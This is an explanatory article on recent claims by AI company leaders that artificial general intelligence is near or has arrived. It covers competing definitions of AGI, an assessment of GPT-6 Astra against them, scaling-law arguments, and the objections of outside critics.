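# Claims that artificial general intelligence is near, and what critics outside the industry say

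## The claim that AGI is near, and who disputes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with intelligence as broad as a human's. Most earlier AI systems did one job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. An AGI could handle most or all of the thinking tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones, and would apply what it learned in one field to others. The dispute is partly about exactly what a system must do to qualify. Since the start of 2025, the leaders of companies that build the most capable AI models have said that AGI is close, and in 2026 some began to say that it had arrived. Philosophers, cognitive scientists, religious bodies and social critics disagree with them, and often with one another.

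### The technology

Nearly all the recent claims concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds a stretch of them to the network, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. A well-trained network gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

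The usual measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Raising *e* to that average gives the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

A network at this stage only continues text. To make it answer questions and carry out tasks, developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model works from those weights and the text it is given, and nothing it works out in one conversation changes the weights for the next. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares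 this to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a file system, and can take many steps towards a goal. A program runs the model in a loop. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next action. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In any such test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. In a test built on video games, one harness might pass on only the current screen while another keeps notes on every earlier move, and the same model could score very differently under the two.

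### Early forecasts and the origin of the term

Confident forecasts are much older than LLMs. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". By the early 1970s researchers realized they had badly underestimated the difficulty, and funders pressed them for useful applications instead. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project revived the ambition in the early 1980s with a ten-year plan, one of whose goals was a machine that could carry on a casual conversation, but confidence collapsed again by the end of the decade. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found a strong tendency to place human-level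 AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. This record is a good reason to discount the confidence of people who build AI, but it does not show that their goals are never reached, since machines can now hold casual conversations, decades later than planned.

By the 1990s many researchers avoided talk of human-level AI and worked on narrower problems. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced it around 2002 as a name for the older, broader goal of human-level AI. Legg co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis. Hassabis described its plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Google bought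 DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI, founded in 2015, wrote AGI into its mission and defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

### Possible, near, here

Public argument tends to conflate the claims that AGI is possible, that it is near, and that it is already here. The first is only that some machine could have intelligence of this breadth. The second adds a date, and the third identifies an existing system as AGI. An existing AGI would prove that AGI is possible, and a proof that it is impossible would refute every forecast of its arrival.

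Claims that AGI is possible, that it is near, and that it is already here need different evidence. The first depends on arguments about minds and computation, the second on trends and how hard the remaining obstacles are, and the third on a definition of AGI and a measurement that fits it. A new benchmark result is direct evidence only of what one system can do on one test, and using it to support a date for AGI takes much more argument.

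Developers also use two stronger terms. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The singularity is the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can keep up.

### What developers have said

The current series of statements began in January 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time discussed the post alongside an interview in which he said that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's term of office, but also called AGI "a very sloppy term". The quoted sentence from the blog is about how to build AGI. It presupposes that AGI is possible and gives no date. Meanwhile, teasers from OpenAI staff fed rumours that the company had already achieved AGI, and before the end of the month Altman told enthusiasts to lower their expectations,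 as Fortune (2025) reported.

His competitors were more willing to give dates. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had both said that AI systems could outsmart humans by 2026. At Davos that January, Amodei also said that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years, according to a second-hand account in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. That puts the date between January 2027 and January 2028. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reports Amodei saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". This is only the earliest date he thought possible, so he would not be proved wrong if 2026 passed without AGI.

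In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. As R&D World noted, he was using a modest definition of AGI, an agent that creates an app that goes viral, is worth a billion dollars for a while, and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, so by his own account they cannot do something that a large group of people did. A critic with a stricter definition could agree with him about what these agents can do and still deny that AGI is here.

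Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. He put himself at "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be "jagged", beating experts at some tasks and failing at others that people find easy, but would manage almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. The percentage expresses his confidence or his sense of how far there is to go, and there is no agreed scale to check it against.

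In May Hassabis said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. Over the summer Musk announced on X that it had arrived, and Altman agreed a few weeks later. Huang, who had already declared AGI achieved, dismissed the discussion as speculative and "made up", so even those who say AGI is here do not agree on what comes with it. In August Altman told Time that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* links this forecast to his hopes for the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, which he thought would be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters".

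OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a historical claim, one that becomes obvious only in retrospect, rather than a statement that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed. That interpretation seems right, and it makes the claim hard to test now.

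A few days later, Huang dropped his earlier qualification and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reported that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

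Hassabis has only made forecasts, and his definition of AGI is the most demanding of the group, a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Other outlets give different figures for the months between, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast changed. If these figures are right, his predicted date has moved earlier, the reverse of the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found. In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and his forecast depends on how soon researchers solve them.

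The newest statements are about superintelligence rather than AGI. On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that how people acted over the next year would matter greatly, as Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) argues that the hypothesis may be the most demanding intellectual problem ever posed, so a model that can help to prove it no longer lacks intelligence, and only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" keep models from surpassing humans in every field. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj wrote. Even if the proof holds, the jaggedness of models'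 abilities, which vary widely between tasks, makes it doubtful that success at one very hard task will extend to every field.

A week later OpenAI marked the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT with an essay in which Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass successive capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favours basing those thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. On 1 December Altman told a conference in Las Vegas that the next generation of models would be "the smartest thing in the universe", according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* reports a more careful version, that they would be the smartest thing that humanity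 knows of. Altman added that people's expectations of AI would have changed completely by the end of 2027.

### What the critics deny

Some critics deny that AGI is possible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both rejected the idea that computers could match the human mind. If they were right, no trend or test score could show that AGI is near. Most AI researchers disagree with them. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt comes close to calling AGI impossible when he tells Barfield that computers will need "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence, but he leaves the question open.

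A larger group denies that AGI is near. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", and most academics in one survey that spring took a similar view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued this the longest. He argues that scaling is an observed trend like Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, and that such trends run out. He says he has been hearing for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year. Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a standard text for believers in computing power, has since praised Marcus for his case against LLMs.

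Critics could be right that scaling alone will not produce AGI and still be wrong about when it will arrive, because developers have added other methods, such as training on checkable problems and agents that use tools. Marcus does make a prediction about timing, at least for the singularity, which he says will not happen this decade.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales disputes only the claim that AGI is already here. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He and Brockman disagree at least as much about what AGI means as about what Astra can do. Brockman could accept Walsh's point, because the AGI he described in the spring was jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, while Walsh has in mind a system that matches all human cognitive capabilities.

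Other critics say the problem is the term "AGI" itself. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, takes OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" and asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Her colleagues Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she sees no stable definition to judge it against. But if no such definition exists, nobody can confirm or rule out that Astra has achieved AGI.

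The remaining objection is that AGI is the wrong goal. Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. It does one specialised thing extremely well, and he concludes that "maybe we don't need AGI right now". Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence when it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Kersting worries more about harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination. Religious and social critics make their own versions of the objection. None of these arguments depends on when AGI arrives, and they would become more pressing if the developers turned out to be right that it is near. In its November essay, OpenAI concedes a little to these critics by accepting that some capability may be too much, but it also says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

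### Who counts as an outside critic

Here, an outside critic is someone who assesses the claims without working for a developer or holding a large stake in one. Walsh, Johnson and Kersting meet this definition. Huang does not, because AI developers are his customers, even though Nvidia is best known for chips. Marcus once built an AI company and sold it to Uber, but he counts as an outsider to the companies whose claims he attacks.

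LeCun is harder to classify as an insider or an outsider. He was at Meta when he made the remark about scaling, but he has since left to start a company that pursues a different approach, so he now has a stake in LLMs falling short. Andrej Karpathy, who observed that the best models can solve complex mathematics and still struggle with "some very dumb problems", co-founded OpenAI and later left. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who left Google in 2023, is also a former insider, but he warns that powerful AI is dangerous and does not dismiss it as far off.

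Insiders do not all agree either. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said around the time of Altman's blog post that the uncertainty was so high that categorical declarations seemed "ungrounded" to him. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggests that companies and universities are still so divided because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies. If so, an insider's optimism may be sincere and may have come before the salary. Universities would also have a disproportionate share of doubters, so a headcount on either side is poor evidence about AGI.

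## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Judging the claims by evidence, rather than by counting experts, requires deciding what the evidence should show. Definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they count as an achievement: paid work, goals reached, new skills learned, or scores on tests of human ability. Many also leave part of their standard unstated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) raises the same questions about "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" that Rebecca Johnson raises about OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans".

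### Doing people's work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this definition into breadth and autonomy. The system has to do many kinds of work well, without a person directing every step. A chatbot that gave excellent advice on every subject but left people to act on it would have breadth but not autonomy.

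Google DeepMind's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", doesn't mention autonomy or the economy. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes the usual idea of AGI as matching human performance at *all* tasks, which is much harder than matching it at most tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the human standard in both definitions could be the best person at a given task, an average person, or one picked at random.

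People can check definitions based on work without needing a theory of the mind. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests an "Economic Turing Test". An agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived.

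The charter definition leaves out everything that nobody pays for, and what it requires changes over time. When software takes over a task, the price of that task usually falls, so it makes up less of the economy's valuable work and the things people still do make up more. A system could take over most of the work people are paid for today without outperforming them at most of the work that is valuable afterwards. The charter has no base year for deciding which work counts as valuable. A system that does well at separate tasks may also be unable to do a whole job. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI approved leave indiscriminately, and the shop fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months.

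### Reaching goals in any environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that does not mention people at all. They imagine an agent interacting with an environment in steps. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Chess is one such environment, in which the actions are moves and the reward comes with a win. They define the agent's "universal intelligence" as

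Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing each action based on what the agent has seen so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that they never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit. Suppose an agent collects 0.8 in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe. The weight is 1/1,024, so this adds about 0.00078 to the agent's score. The same reward in a 20-bit environment adds about 0.00000076. An agent that plays superb chess and fails everywhere else scores almost nothing, because nearly all its terms are close to zero.

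Nobody can compute this number. Confirming K for an environment would mean ruling out every shorter program by running it and checking what it produces. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Finding a 500-bit program shows that K is at most 500, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

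Researchers can approximate Legg and Hutter's measure by sampling environments. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that puts agents through automatically generated environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists it among the proposed tests of general intelligence. Even an exact score would not settle whether a system is an AGI, because Legg and Hutter's formula measures degrees of intelligence and contains no threshold. The formula also leaves out the limited resources any real system has to work with, as Fletcher and Khan object, so an agent that found the best action by trying every possible plan would score extremely well.

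### Learning new skills

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A calculator does not meet this definition, however accurate it is, because it never has to adapt.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, developed a related account in 2019. He argues that developers can make a system perform well at almost any task with enough data or tuning, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He instead measures how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, they are equally good at chess, but on Chollet's account the first is more intelligent.

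That proviso is the main difficulty in applying the definition to LLMs. A model has read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes, which counts heavily against it if the text qualifies as experience. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, takes this view. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. A defender of LLMs could reply that people start with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which nobody knows how to count either.

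Chollet's benchmarks avoid the problem by using tasks where earlier reading should be little help. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent has to explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan. Counting the agent's moves measures how efficiently it learns inside the game, but not how much training it needed beforehand.

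### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. Its performance scale starts at "No AI". An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A system at any level may be narrow or general. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "Emerging". Aguilera Briones notes that the proposal matches most earlier uses of the term "AGI" to the next level, "Competent AGI".

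The scheme lets people describe what a system is good at without giving a single verdict. But Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points to large gaps. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks to use, say how many tasks make a system general, or explain how to make the comparison with humans, so two people could apply the levels to the same model and honestly disagree.

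Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks a system only needs to be general to count as AGI. Under this definition, an AGI can be bad at most things. He argues that the first LLMs were already general, though barely articulate, because there was no fixed limit to what a user could ask of them, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. "We got AGI when we started to have language", he told Musser. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford first made the argument in 2023.

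*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines an AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They measure an AI's abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that nearly all the major individual intelligence tests have drawn on since around 2000. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

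GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* breaks the totals down by ability. GPT-4 got 8 for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing and 4 for mathematics, but zero for reasoning on the spot, vision, hearing and storing long-term memories. GPT-5 got 9 for general knowledge, the full 10 for both reading and writing and mathematics, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing and 4 for vision, but still zero for storing long-term memories. Working memory, retrieval from long-term memory and speed together added 9 points for GPT-4 and 11 for GPT-5. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for these two models.

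This is the most concrete of the definitions, but it borrows tests that psychologists designed for people, and a machine may pass or fail them for reasons that would not apply to a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioners' body language. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly worry that a model with a search engine can seem to remember facts well when it is only looking them up. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that a bad measure can leave us understanding something less well than a vague idea would, as when happiness is defined as the number of smiles a day.

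### GPT-6 Astra under ten definitions

A week after OpenAI launched Astra, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The society noted that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman had specified a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. For some of the oldest tests, such as Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, it found evidence only from earlier GPT models.

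In the table, "unknown" means that no published result for Astra settles the question.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | They held that the LLMs of 2023 already qualified |
| An agent that builds a short-lived billion-dollar app (Huang, March 2026) | Met, on Huang's word | He declared it achieved before Astra's release |
| "Emerging AGI" (Google DeepMind) | Met | ChatGPT and Gemini had already reached this level |
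| "Competent AGI" (Google DeepMind) | Unknown | The scheme has no agreed set of tasks |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Unknown | Nobody has compared Astra with workers across the economy |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | Unknown | Astra learned efficiently in closed games, which are only part of the range |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Unknown | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no threshold |
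| Imitation game (Turing) | Unknown | The AGI Society cites only earlier GPT models |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met, by inference | Astra's learning does not last beyond a session |
| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met | Marcus estimates one or two |

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. There is at least relevant evidence on whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on the realistic office tasks of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. This is a lot of office work for a machine to do by itself, but success rates on selected tasks don't show how it compares with people who do such work for a living. The closest thing to an official view on Chollet's definition comes from ARC Prize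 co-founder Mike Knoop, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for Astra, so the verdict on the ten abilities is an inference from what Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri of the consultancy Forrester concede about it. They class Astra as an early "competent AGI" on their own three criteria of learning, collaboration and building tools. But they accept that its learning is limited to a single session and that its collaboration is unreliable, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports. A system that keeps nothing between sessions cannot get full marks for storing long-term memories.

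Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up their ten tasks for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus, who has money on the outcome, estimates that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra an AGI, and it distinguished abilities that nobody has tested from abilities that Astra lacks. It also refused to credit Astra with other models' work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had generated it. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof. Some verdicts might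 change under a definition that allowed a company to count all its models together.

Aguilera Briones found much the same pattern with the weaker models of 2024 and 2025. He used five families of definition to judge the claim that these models were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently.

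### Whether any threshold exists

A critic can accept all the results in the table and still think it pointless to look for the right row. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called *g*. Because of this correlation, an examiner can give a person a few tests and estimate their results on the rest. Models have no such regular profile. GPT-5 scores perfectly in mathematics but cannot form a lasting memory, a combination that would suggest a neurological disorder in a person. This unevenness supports Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter's argument that humans and machines cannot be placed on a single scale. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists even in people. She says that mental abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and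 flexibly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners.

A model's score on the scale from Hendrycks and colleagues depends heavily on how its ten abilities are combined. With equal weights, GPT-5 gets 57%. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would get about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Taken literally, that would mean scoring a system by its lowest mark, and GPT-5 would get zero. Because the same model could get any of these three scores, it makes little sense to say that it is 57% of the way to AGI.

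However, a system that got full marks for every ability would score 100% under any weighting, including the one based on its weakest part. Uneven progress undermines the percentages given for partial success, but "performs all cognitive tasks at expert level" is still a coherent standard. Testing for it wouldn't require a list of every task. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs any task they like and does not reveal it to the machine in advance. Repeating this with different tasks would sample the range. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. A changing series of tests is compatible with that view.

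Defining AGI as performing all tasks at expert level answers the objection, but no human meets that standard. A system that did would be close to what most researchers call superintelligence, and one that fell well short of it could still replace a great many workers. The definition is clear, but it provides no way to set a lower threshold, which is what the argument about Astra concerns.

Aguilera Briones suggests that people keep disagreeing about that lower line because AGI may be what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, in the 1950s, called an "essentially contested concept". People dispute the proper use of such concepts, which include democracy and art, endlessly without anyone being confused. Calling something a work of art partly praises it. The concept also has many parts, which people rank differently, and new cases can change it. "Intelligence" fits this description quite well. Gallie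 also required the rival uses to descend from a shared original example. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition, though the human mind seems a reasonable candidate for the example. If AGI is an essentially contested concept, more evidence about what models can do won't end the dispute by itself. The Huxiu commentary's argument that AGI cannot have arrived, because people would have stopped arguing if it had, would also fail, since people could go on arguing long after machines could do everything.

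Definitions explain some of the disagreement about dates but leave a substantial part unexplained, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. The part that definitions explain is large. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. But people with similar training who work in the same organisations, look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions.

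### AGI as a research goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors argue in a 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who want quite different things appear to be working towards one goal. They say that such a vague goal also encourages bad science, since nobody can say what result would count as failure. They add that hype and funding, rather than scientific merit, can decide which goals the field pursues, and that promising generality lets developers put off hard decisions about what a system is for. They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue a variety of them, and include more people in choosing them.

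The argument is strongest against using AGI to organise research, where "predict protein structures" is plainly a better instruction than "build general intelligence". It is a weaker reason to drop the subject, because developers are trying to build systems that can do nearly everything, and outsiders need a name for that goal. The history of LLMs also counts against the argument to some extent, because training on one broad task produced abilities that researchers had previously pursued one at a time.

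### Who has moved the bar

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit its conclusion. One charge against developers is that they dropped physical tasks from the definition. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This standard is lower than the earlier ones and closer to what the technology could do.

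OpenAI's leaders have applied inconsistent standards for AGI rather than consistently lenient ones. In September 2025 Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future GPT-8 would count as AGI if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, and Deutsch agreed that it would. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says that if GPT-8 were to solve quantum gravity* objects that even this would not show mastery across many subjects. A year later Brockman said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there", although he had no such discovery by Astra to cite. He also told reporters, according to Huxiu, that AGI no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept, but no test result could count against a claim about AGI in that spiritual sense.

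Critics have raised the bar too. Musser recalls that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, as it did when programs beat people at chess and Go. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* directs the complaint at Marcus in particular. He helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet. Forrester says several of these look more like superintelligence, which is fair, since they include Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-calibre books that hardly any well-educated adult could produce. But the suggestion that he raised the bar in response to Astra is unfair, because Marcus and Brundage published the list at the end of 2024, before the definition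 and well before the model. Astra also appears to fail the easier standard of a well-educated adult.

Changing a test is also different from changing the standard. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned that a machine could play world-class chess without being able to do anything else, so it was sensible to stop using chess as a sign of general intelligence. ARC Prize has openly replaced its benchmark twice as models improved. The problem is choosing the standard after seeing the result. Agüera y Arcas avoids this because he has held since 2023 that generality is enough, and Marcus avoids it with his much harder list of ten tasks. Huang's post in September gave no definition. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus complained this confused the debate, and he is right about that, whether or not one accepts his list.

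## The argument from trends

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years extend a trend that somebody has already measured. The argument has four steps:

1. More computing power has lowered models' prediction error by a predictable amount.
2. As the error fell, models became able to do more.
3. Computing power and the other inputs to training will keep growing.
4. Models will therefore reach human-level ability within a few years.

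How many years away AGI is depends on how it is defined, because a more demanding definition requires models to improve further. Forecasters have also changed which trend they extend. They first used prediction error, then the inputs to AI development, and now mostly use the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### Scaling laws

In January 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei published a comparison of language models of many sizes. The errors followed a scaling law, a measured regularity linking a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. For computing power the law was

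L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the computing power that goes into training and L is the average of −log *p*, the error from which perplexity comes. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A model with an error of 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20, and ten times the computing power would bring these down to 2.67 and 14.5. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the computing power, about a million times as much. Developers could use the law to predict the error of an expensive model from cheap small ones before they paid for it. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its revised formula also had a floor that no amount of computing power removes, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

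Neither formula predicts what a model will be able to do. The error is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by getting better at names and stock phrases while still failing at logic. Early in 2025, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus listed four things that an AGI should do reliably: apply an abstraction to cases unlike those in its training, reason over abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without inventing facts, and understand complicated sentences. He had published the same list in 2001, and in his view nobody had found a principled solution to any of the four. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, could not reliably multiply 20-digit numbers. He saw almost no chance that a system able to do almost any human cognitive task would arrive within two to three years, a forecast that runs until early 2028.

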